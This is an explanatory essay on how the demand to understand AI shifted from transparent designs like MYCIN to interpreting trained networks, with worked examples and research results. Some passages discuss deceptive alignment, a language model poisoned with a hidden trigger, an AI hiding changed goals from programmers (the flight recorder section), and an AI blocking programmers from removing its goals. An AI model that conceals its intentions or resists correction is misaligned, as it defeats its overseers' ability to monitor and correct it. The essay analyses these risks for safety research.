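# From Transparent Design to Interpreting Trained Networks: How the Demand to Understand AI Changed

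## What it means to understand an AI system

To understand an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, roughly, to know how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers usually know this about a machine because they designed its parts. The builders of most current AI do not, because they design a procedure that produces the system as a very long list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the problem, that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

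People concerned about AI safety have long wanted someone to understand how AI systems work, but the kind of understanding they ask for has changed. Early safety writers wanted builders to use parts they already understood. Systems trained on data then succeeded without anyone understanding their parts in advance, and researchers turned to examining them after training.

"Understanding" an AI system can mean several things, and people often do not say which one they mean. A network small enough to run on paper can show how these meanings differ.

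### Written rules and trained weights

A programmer can write a one-line program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Anyone who reads the line knows what the program does and can edit it to change the behaviour. The rule-based medical programs of the 1970s worked like this with many more rules, as does logic-based AI in general. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI), people typically write the statements in logic-based AI by hand, and the axioms of the logic fix exactly what each statement means.

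A neural network contains no such line. It consists of simple units, and Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe what one unit does. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A very common choice of function leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into 0, which one can write as max(0, total). The units stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. (People often say "weights" for all the adjustable numbers, biases included.)

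Training sets those numbers. It starts from small random values, then repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones on a set of examples and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that the examples specify what the last layer has to produce but not what the layers in between should do, which is why those layers are called hidden. The training algorithm determines what they do, and nobody writes down the result.

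### A network small enough to work by hand

The same chapter gives a network for the exactly-one rule. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and has two hidden units, h1 and h2:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs, so one can run them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
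| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network is right every time. A computer stores it roughly as a list of numbers: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. These are the four weights into the hidden units, the two hidden biases, the two weights into the output, and the output bias. Nothing in the list resembles the words "exactly one", so a reader who saw only the list would have to work out the rule.

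The rule can be worked out from the numbers. The first four are all 1, so both hidden units receive x1 + x2, and the network responds only to this sum, s, not to which input was on. For inputs of 0 and 1, h1 equals s. The bias of −1 keeps h2 at 0 until s passes 1, after which h2 equals s − 1. The output is therefore s when s is at most 1, and s − 2(s − 1), or 2 − s, when s is greater. Since s can only be 0, 1 or 2, the output is 1 when s is 1 and 0 otherwise. This matches the rule, because s is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

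The network needs its hidden units to produce the bend in the middle. Without them, it could only compute a weighted sum plus a constant, which cannot rise and then fall. *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the best such formula, judged by squared error, outputs 0.5 for all four cases.

This example is much easier to understand than a real network. The textbook uses weights chosen by hand and notes that training would usually not produce whole numbers like these. Real networks can also have billions of weights, while this one has nine.

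### Four things people could mean

Someone who has all nine numbers has complete access to the network but may still have no idea what it does. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write out the weights of a network that plays the bat-and-ball game Breakout. Researchers at MIT had earlier reported one such network, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were not zero. Goworek's team gave one of Astra's Breakout networks to Astra itself and to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, and each translated the weights back into an ordinary program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. The models also translated the weights faithfully when the team told them nothing about the game.

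Then the team trained networks in the normal way on three new games and asked Astra to read them. Astra recovered where things sit on the board but mostly missed how the games work, such as which action does what. It had full access in both cases, so the difference seems to come from how the weights were made. A model had produced the Breakout network's weights by turning a plan into numbers, so there was a plan to find. These are preliminary results on small networks from a three-day sprint, but they suggest that publishing a model's weights isn't enough to make the model understood.

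Someone can predict a network's answers without understanding how it works. The table above lists the network's answers for all four inputs, and someone could memorise it without knowing that hidden units exist. Correct predictions also don't show which mechanism produced the answers. A second network, which computes max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), gives the same four answers by taking the difference between its inputs, without counting anything.

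This makes some tests of explanations weaker than they look. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), researchers gave language models the weights of a network that predicts death within a month after a type of brain haemorrhage. They asked the language models to explain what the network "actually computes" and to provide a simple model that reproduces its predictions, and told them that the simple model would be checked against the network's own output. That is a good check, and it will catch an explanation made up from general medical knowledge, but it cannot by itself distinguish counting from differencing.

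A complete and correct explanation of one output can leave someone with a false picture of the system. For the input (0, 1), h2 contributes nothing, h1 passes on the sum, and the answer is 1. A person who had heard only this explanation would reasonably conclude that the network adds its inputs, and would expect 2 for the input (1, 1). The answer for (1, 1) is actually 0, because h1 adds 2 and h2 subtracts 2.

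An account of the whole mechanism covers all inputs, including ones nobody has tried. The rise-and-fall formula correctly gives an output of 1 when both inputs are 0.5, and −1 when the inputs are 3 and 0. The rule "exactly one input is 1" gets both cases wrong. In that sense the formula is the better account of the network, because the rule only describes what the network does on the inputs its designers had in mind.

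Even here, there may be no single account of how the network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, say that a mechanistic explanation needs both a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the parts of the network that carry it out. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the same exactly-one rule and tested every possible sub-network. They found 85 that reproduced the rule perfectly on their own. Each of these had, on average, 535.8 interpretations of its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activity. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of such interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

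Méloux and colleagues concede that having several readings may not matter to someone who wants explanations only for prediction and control, and that toy networks might mislead about large ones. Training a network on several rules at once also reduced the number of readings. Still, they found no network with only one reading of this kind, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who believes the problem goes away at scale. The same problem affects the algebra above, where one could equally read h1 as "at least one input is on" and h2 as "both are on", and get "at least one but not both", which fits all four rows. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) asks what any such finding establishes about a mechanism and what it leaves unresolved, which seems like the right habit.

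### By design or after the fact

People can come to understand a system's mechanism in two broad ways. A system is transparent by design if its builders made it so that people can read how it works from its parts, without a separate investigation. The one-line program is transparent in this sense. Post hoc interpretation means working out, after training, what a learned system computes or why it gave an output. The algebra on the nine numbers would have been post hoc interpretation if training had produced them. A system is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow how it works even with full access to its numbers.

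Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes a similar distinction with a slightly different boundary. He separates transparency ("how does the model work?") from post hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"), and he counts attempts to uncover what a network's parameters do as transparency, whenever they happen. He admits that the division is not absolute. The strictest kind of transparency he describes requires a person to be able to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

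The two-input network is transparent by that test, but many hand-written systems are not. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. MIRI raises the same doubt about size, noting that a logical system with 200 rules may be easy enough to follow but asking whether one with 100,000 would be. Even when people wrote every line of a system, it may be too large for anyone to keep in mind at once. The assumption that rules are transparent and networks are not is therefore only a decent first guess. The vocabulary also hasn't settled since Lipton complained about it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

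### What a demand for understanding has to specify

For many uses none of this matters much, since one can test the system and see whether it works. Understanding matters more for safety because tests cover only the situations that someone tried. Four tests cover every case of the exactly-one rule, but twenty yes-or-no inputs already allow 1,048,576 combinations, and nobody can list everything a user might type into a language model. The counting network and the differencing network pass the same four tests, but when both inputs are 0.5, the first answers 1 and the second answers 0. A surprise like that does little harm in a system that recommends films. MIRI quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 about applications where a failure can injure people or damage the environment, and where nobody can reverse a wrong decision. In those applications, a serious drawback of neural networks is that no one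 can feasibly prove they perform well on all input combinations. A worse possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other goal. Barez and colleagues judge that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to it, and they say it is unclear whether current methods for looking inside a model are adequate.

Someone who demands that we understand AI systems for the sake of safety should therefore answer five questions, and the answers together make up a standard of understanding.

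1. What should someone understand? It might be the training procedure, the finished network or one particular answer.
2. When? Builders who must understand a design before they run it face a different task from investigators who have a finished network to experiment on.
3. How completely? Astra's grasp of the layout of a game board is some understanding. It is a long way from a program that matches every move.
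4. By whom? Candidates include the builder, an outside expert, the person a decision affects and, lately, another AI model.
5. To justify what? People have wanted understanding in order to trust a system, to contest its decisions, to release it, or to claim that it will never do some particular thing.

The cases in the following sections differ on all five questions, which are the basis for comparing them. The answers also constrain each other. Lipton observes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it and interpretation adds nothing. Ruling out a behaviour altogether requires far more than accuracy. In another test, Goworek and colleagues had Astra read the raw weights of small language models, one of which had been poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger would set off malicious behaviour. Astra identified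 the poisoned model in all 10 runs, but never found the trigger or described the behaviour. That might be enough to justify keeping a model off the market, but not to predict what it would do.

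## MYCIN and the expert systems that explained themselves

MYCIN is the best-known early example of an AI system that people could read. Researchers at Stanford University began work on it in 1972 to advise doctors on treating infections. It is an expert system, a program that stores what human specialists know and uses it to give advice. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, argues that both experts and the people who consult such a program are more likely to accept it if it can explain its actions. The doctors using MYCIN were therefore the people meant to understand it, so that they could decide whether to take its advice.

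### A consultation, step by step

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consists of if-then rules. The original system had 200, and by 1978 it had almost 500, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*. For example, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), is rod-shaped and grows in air, then it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The rules use 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program can print any rule as a sentence.

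The program works backwards from the question it has to answer, a method called backward chaining. It starts with a goal rule, which is roughly that if some organism requires therapy, the program should list the drugs that might work and pick the best. It has no information about any organism yet, so it looks for rules that could establish whether one requires therapy. Under Rule 090, organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. The program then has to determine whether a given organism is significant, and it has five rules for this. Under one of them, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule can infer where the sample came from, so the program prompts the doctor for that information.

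The program repeats this procedure for every fact a rule needs. It asks the doctor for laboratory results straight away, but it tries to infer most other facts from its rules and asks only if they fail. If one condition of a rule is false, the program drops the rule without asking about the remaining conditions.

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so most rules carry a certainty factor, a number between −1 (definitely false) and +1 (definitely true). Suppose the program holds that an organism is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, a rod with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. The program takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor of 0.8. The conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae gets 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two positive factors like this:

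CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

If the second rule contributes 0.5, it closes half of the remaining distance to certainty, and the combined certainty is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The order of the two rules does not affect the result.

The formula is easy to follow, but the numbers that go into it are harder to understand. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, concedes that the total approaches 1 very quickly when many rules agree. Ten rules at 0.3 each give 0.97. The chapter also reports that most of the factors combine how likely a conclusion is with how harmful it would be to miss. One rule for burned patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw the number on the screen could not tell how much of it reflected probability and how much reflected caution. The team kept the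 scheme because the program performed well with it.

During a consultation the program records every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and why any of them failed, and it builds its explanations from this record. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category. It then lists three facts already established and prints the rule that needs the doctor's answer: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one step up the chain of rules and shows the one that uses the category to identify the organism.

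The HOW command moves down the chain of reasoning. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), it displays rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor then asks how it established the gram stain, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

These explanations can hardly be made up, since the program prints the rules it used to reach its advice. But the explanation routines cannot read the code that decides which rule to try next, so programmers had to build their own knowledge of that code into the routines. The early version also chose drugs with ordinary program code instead of rules, so it could not justify those choices the way it justified a diagnosis.

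### How good the advice was

A program can clearly explain bad advice, so the team also tested MYCIN's advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in a medical journal in 1979, describes a blinded comparison on ten difficult meningitis cases. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked the cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

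Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
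| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings out of 80 separate it from the best faculty member, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. Their statistical test rules out that all ten prescribers were equally good, but it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. Still, doing about as well as Stanford's infectious disease faculty on hard cases is a strong result for a program, and in this case people did not have to give up performance to get readable rules.

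The judges rated prescriptions and never saw MYCIN's answers to WHY or HOW, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone. Nor does it show whether practising doctors would accept the program. By Lipton's argument, someone who only wanted good prescriptions could have relied on the ratings and ignored the rules.

### What the rules left out

The test results suggested another use for MYCIN. If its rules held the knowledge of specialists in readable form, medical students should be able to learn from them. William Clancey, a member of the team, worked on a tutoring program called GUIDON that used the rules in this way, and he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, worked out what was missing. (The paper appeared in a journal in 1983.)

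The first thing missing was the medical justification for the rules. One rule is that the program should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact appears in MYCIN, so the program can print the rule but cannot explain why it is right. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification. A doctor might well give tetracycline to a child whom no other drug would save, but needs to know that the harm is stained teeth to make that decision sensibly.

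The second thing the rules left out was the strategy. One rule links steroid treatment to certain bacteria, and its conditions make the program establish that the patient has meningitis before it asks whether the meningitis is bacterial. Whoever wrote the rule had a reason for this order but didn't record it. Other parts of the order are arbitrary. The program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it considers alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). A student watching the questions could easily mistake this order for a method of diagnosis.

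Even basic relations were missing. Nowhere did MYCIN's knowledge base state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The experts could not always have written down the missing justifications. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors often couldn't, or took so long that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. Justifications also have no natural end. The justification for the tetracycline rule soon reaches the chemistry of how the drug binds, and how far to go depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do. An explanation can also satisfy people and be wrong. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited the explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

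Clancey wrote a program that supplied some of the missing reasons behind MYCIN's rules. It linked the 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to a general script of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program prints that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. A later system, NEOMYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts so that it could explain the strategy as well. MYCIN was not unusual in lacking such explanations. Swartout, who worked on explanations for a program that advised on the heart drug digitalis, describes the traditional methods of explanation as displaying prepared text or translating the program's code into English.

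A doctor can see from a trace of this kind exactly which rules led to the advice. But a program can be perfectly readable without showing whether its rules should be believed.

### The safety argument for explicit programs

The MYCIN team wanted explanations so that doctors would accept the program, but Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote about AI, wanted readable programs so that people would stay in control of them. In a 1977 passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 survey of transparency for MIRI, she compares AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them. She asks how to write programs that tend to leave control in human hands, and part of her answer is that they should be "intelligible and explicit", so that nobody has to work out what is going on from the code or from procedures whose purpose is obscure.

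MYCIN only partly meets this demand. Its individual rules are explicit, but its strategy is implicit in the order of their conditions, which is much the sort of problem Boden warned about. Clancey found this problem a few years later in MYCIN, whose designers had made intelligibility one of their goals.

John Fox, who worked on the safety of medical AI, wanted more than readable code. In 1993 he argued that many branches of engineering no longer rely on testing alone, because they have design theories that can predict how a system will fail before anyone builds it. He thought AI might be able to do the same with formal methods, in which designers state precisely what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does it. In a 2000 book, Fox and Das asked whether AI systems "work for good reasons." MYCIN's trace could not show this, for the reasons Clancey gave.

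For the tetracycline rule, for example, a designer could try to prove that the program never recommends the drug when the recorded age is under 8, whatever else the doctor types. Such a proof would cover every possible consultation, including those nobody had tested.

Fox acknowledged that formal methods were slow and hard to use, and perhaps practical only for fairly modest systems. A proof is also only as good as the specification, and the people who write the specification have to foresee the hazards. The tetracycline proof would not help if a nurse typed the wrong age, or if a new drug that stained teeth came on the market and nobody updated the specification. Fox also worried that every safety method he considered, including testing, depends on the design team predicting the circumstances in which people will use the system. He called this unrealistic because the world can interact with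 a system in too many ways. MIRI also quotes Bowen and Hinchey, who wrote in 1995 that even in one of the most cited applications of formal methods, developers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

The safety case for transparent design was thus weaker than it may seem, since even its advocates thought it worked best for small systems in predictable settings. They still preferred it to the alternative because a designer who can read a program can at least look for hazards in it.

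### Reading rules out of a trained network

Neural networks made even that difficult. In 1996 Whitby, another writer whom MIRI quotes, complained that people can test such software on many cases and see that it works without ever knowing exactly how. By then, well before deep learning took over the field, some researchers were already trying to recover readable rules from trained networks, which is post hoc interpretation by the definition given earlier. A well-known example is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996. It queries a trained network and builds a decision tree that imitates it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, so a person can follow it much as they would MYCIN's rules.

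The small network from the previous section, which answers 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, is enough to show the basic idea:

1. Leave the trained network as it is and feed it inputs. The network gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four combinations.
2. Pick a question that helps to separate the answers, such as "is the first input on?", and sort the inputs by it.
3. Look at each branch. Both still contain a 0 and a 1, so ask in each of them whether the second input is on.
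4. Stop when the answers within a branch agree, or when the tree has grown as large as a reader can manage.
5. Compare the tree with the network and count how often they give the same answer.

The last figure is called fidelity. It differs from accuracy, because a tree that copies the network's mistakes has high fidelity but poor accuracy. The full tree agrees with the network on all four inputs. A shorter tree could drop the second question from the branch where the first input is on and always answer 1 there. It would then agree on three inputs out of four, a fidelity of 75%. The trade-off between fidelity and size is usually much harsher on real problems, since a tree that follows a large network closely may be too big for anyone to read.

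Querying the network has a big advantage over learning a tree from the original data, because the network can label any number of new inputs. Each question in the tree splits the data into smaller groups, so a tree learned from the original data soon runs short of examples. LIME, a later method for explaining single decisions, also fits a simple model to a network's outputs, but only for inputs close to the one being explained.

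The tree still describes only behaviour. The procedure would produce exactly the same tree for the differencing network from the previous section. Fidelity also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison, which here were only 0s and 1s.

This matters a lot if the tree is supposed to justify a safety claim. MIRI cites Taylor's 2005 work on extracting rules from networks so that researchers could formally analyze the rules for safety, but judges those methods still fairly primitive and not yet widely applicable. Even a flawless analysis of the extracted rules would apply to the network only where the two agree. MYCIN had no such gap, since the rules the doctor read were the ones the program ran. An extracted tree with 99% fidelity still differs from the network in one case in a hundred, and those cases might include the dangerous ones.

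## Friendly AI and the demand to understand a design before running it

A decision tree that disagrees with its network in one case out of a hundred is good enough for many purposes, but the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became MIRI, worried about a kind of system for which that would not be good enough. Its researchers expected AI systems to eventually start improving themselves and become far more capable than people, perhaps very quickly. I. J. Good had proposed this in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody could count on correcting such a system once it had gone wrong, so the institute wanted the people building it to understand the design before they ran it.

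Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, described what such a design might look like in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Nobody had built such an AI, so his designs were untested proposals.

### Goals that programmers could trace

Yudkowsky distinguishes supergoals, which an AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values because they lead to a supergoal. A Friendly AI would have one supergoal, Friendliness, and what he calls a cleanly causal goal system, which contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal in such a system is just a belief that one event leads to another. Calling an event desirable means only that the AI predicts it will lead to the supergoal.

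Suppose the programmers want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself. They could make self-improvement a second supergoal and give it more weight than Friendliness, but Yudkowsky calls this an incorrect hack. Instead, they should give the AI their reason for wanting it to improve, which is presumably that a more capable Friendly AI would help people more. If the AI then learned that some improvement would help nobody, it would have no reason to pursue it, whereas an AI with self-improvement as a supergoal would still do so.

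He works through a small example with numbers. An AI has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, and it has the goal of causing a loud noise, worth 100. During a thunderstorm it observes that flashes of light come shortly before loud noises. It gives a probability of 80% to the hypothesis that the flashes cause the noises, in which case a flash should produce a noise 95% of the time. Flashing the monitor is therefore worth 100 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 76, minus a cost of 1. (His full calculation allows for coincidental lightning and gives 74.24.)

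The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis was right and a noise followed in 76, it was right but no noise followed in 4, and it was wrong in 20. The silence rules out the 76, so the hypothesis holds in 4 of the remaining 24 worlds, or about 17%. A second silence would lower that to about 1%. Another flash would then be worth about 0.94, which is less than the AI gives up by flashing, so it would stop.

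Someone wondering why the monitor was flashing could trace the number back to the goal, much as MYCIN's WHY command moved up the chain of rules. MYCIN asked its questions in a partly arbitrary order, but in a cleanly causal system every subgoal would by definition have a reason that could be traced this way.

Yudkowsky favoured clean goals less for their readability than because he thought designers were prone to rationalise messy ones and he wanted an AI that could correct a mistaken subgoal by learning more facts. He also warned against reading his diagrams too literally. A box labelled "Fulfill user requests" might stand for a complex of memories and abstracted experiences. An inspector could therefore follow the arrow from "flash" to "noise" without knowing what the AI counts as a noise.

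### Taking the programmers' word

A young AI could not work out many of these links by itself. The programmers would have to tell it, for example, that curiosity leads to discoveries. Yudkowsky calls such a statement a programmer affirmation and wants the AI to treat it as evidence. Its weight depends on how much more likely the programmers are to say it if it is true than if it is false. He illustrates this with 100,000 possible worlds, using numbers he admits he made up.

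| | Programmer says it does | Programmer says it doesn't | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity leads to discoveries (10,000 worlds) | 9,000 | 100 | 900 |
| It doesn't (90,000 worlds) | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 |

The AI starts with a probability of 10%. If the programmer says that curiosity does lead to discoveries, only the first column remains, and the probability rises to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9%. The increase is so large because the AI expects a false affirmation only once in 10,000 cases, which is why the bottom row has a 9. If it expected one in 100, the same statement would raise the probability to only 91%, and if it expected one in 10, to 50%.

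The programmers therefore have to be honest, even about how sure they are. If one in five of the statements they label 99% certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will eventually treat "99%" as 80%. Yudkowsky acknowledges a circularity in this, because the AI's trust in the programmers rests partly on what they have told it. He replies that the AI can test how reliable they are, but concedes that if it started out believing their statements were worthless, reassurance might never change that.

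Affirmations would show an inspector which beliefs rest on somebody's word, as MYCIN's reply "You said so" did. They also address Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's rules came without their reasons. An affirmed belief also starts without reasons, but the AI is supposed to supply them by checking the claim against its own experience, until the programmers' word no longer matters.

The lessons Yudkowsky wants programmers to teach in this way include avoiding "obscuration", meaning anything that interferes with the programmers' view of the AI, whether deliberate or not. Keeping the AI readable then depends partly on the AI itself, and one whose goals had gone wrong would be the least likely to cooperate.

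### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky's "flight recorder" is meant for a case in which a fault changes a capable AI's goals. The AI might realise that the programmers would now want to stop it, and so pretend to be Friendly while hiding the change. If nobody saw the intention to hide before the AI acted on it, everything would look normal afterwards.

The recorder would work as follows:

1. Run the AI on entirely deterministic hardware, so that the same inputs at the same moments always produce the same states.
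2. Record every external input and every change to the code, with timing precise to the nearest tick of the computer's clock, on a medium that nobody can overwrite.
3. To examine some past moment, reset the clocks and replay the record up to that point, which reconstructs the AI's exact state.

A full replay would confirm that the record contains everything that had reached the AI. Yudkowsky considers it more important that investigators would have unlimited time to search the replay for the moment when the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions" appeared, however briefly. To keep its intentions hidden, an AI would have to defeat every tool that people might invent later, as well as the ones they already had.

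A full replay would take as much computing as the AI has used in its entire existence, so checking a three-year-old project might take three years. People would also have to build, without help from the AI, the tools for searching the states. Yudkowsky expected only very large and well-funded projects to manage a full replay, and he thought it would relieve anxiety far more than it reduced risk.

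His less demanding version is a subsystem that continuously writes readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a tamper-proof log. This works only if the AI's wish to hide is visible at the level of detail the log records, a person can recognise it, and it is logged before the AI can act on it.

Both versions are a partial retreat from understanding a design in advance. A recorded state is a very long list of numbers that someone still has to interpret, so the method's backup was the kind of investigation it was supposed to make unnecessary. *Creating Friendly AI* lists neural networks, along with an AI's concepts and memories, as material that people cannot read.

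### Why safety could not wait

Yudkowsky soon abandoned most of the design. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, updated the account of what Friendliness is. Two years later, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods, and he developed them in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Its argument for choosing understandable methods from the start goes roughly like this:

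1. A Friendly AI will improve itself over and over, and its goal has to survive every round precisely.
2. Neural networks are opaque. Users have no idea how a network makes its decisions, and nobody can easily change that.
3. Evolutionary programming, which produces programs by random variation and selection, is inexact. The resulting code does what people asked most of the time, in the conditions they tested, and may do something else on the side.
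4. Researchers refined both techniques over decades without thinking about these requirements.
5. So developers cannot take a finished design based on such techniques and bolt safety on when they need it.

In his "nightmare scenario", mature, powerful and publicly available techniques combine into an unsafe AI, but nobody can use them to build a safe one without redoing three decades of work.

The demand for precision makes sense if errors accumulate. An AI with a 99.9% chance of keeping its goal intact through each rewrite has only about a 37% chance of still having it after 1,000 rewrites. Raising that chance to 99% would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per rewrite. But errors need not accumulate if people can test each version and correct it before the next rewrite.

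Yudkowsky had a reason to doubt that people could always make those corrections. In an example from *Creating Friendly AI*, programmers want to remove one of an AI's three supergoals, all of which the AI regards as correct by definition. If it lets them, its future self will work towards only two of those goals instead of all three, so it stops them. The book's remedy is to have the AI treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses about what is Friendly, so that a correction counts as new information. The goals would then not have to be right from the start. The design would still need some precision, though, because whatever made the AI accept corrections would have to survive every rewrite.

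The claim about neural networks was fair in 2008, when the available methods mostly produced approximations like Craven and Shavlik's trees. But it described the limits of those methods and did not rule out better ones. The claim about evolved programs also had good support. Muehlhauser's 2013 survey for MIRI quotes Mitchell, who wrote in 1998 that such programs often contain many irrelevant parts and that finding the core by hand is sometimes almost impossible.

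Yudkowsky had conceded in 2001 that evolution under close supervision might work, although he thought it substantially less safe and advised against it. He also saw that such projects might win anyway, because with enough computing power "the underlying theory may not need to be fully baked." So when the institute argued for understanding, it never claimed that people needed it to build powerful AI.

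The step to the conclusion is weaker. Yudkowsky compares the situation to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had to repair old software that could not handle dates after 1999. He notes that this was very expensive but not a global catastrophe. The comparison shows that fixing a design late can be expensive, but not that it is impossible. The conclusion follows only if the first serious failure would leave nobody able to make repairs.

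Responding to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which reprints part of the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen objected that the argument gave engineers nothing to work with. He pointed out that engineers start from inherited designs and refine them through repeated testing. He compared the advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high" and asked where people who want to program a Friendly AI should begin. The complaint is reasonable, since the chapter has much more on which methods to avoid than on which to use.

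### Tanks and smiling faces

The chapter's best-known illustration is a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back for testing, but the Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky notes that the story may be apocryphal, but it still shows how a test can miss an error when the test data share an accidental pattern with the training data.

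Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

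In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behaviour that brings it rewards, with one kind of neural network. Hibbard regarded reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, so the failure of one primitive network revealed little about it. He also found Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory, since it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

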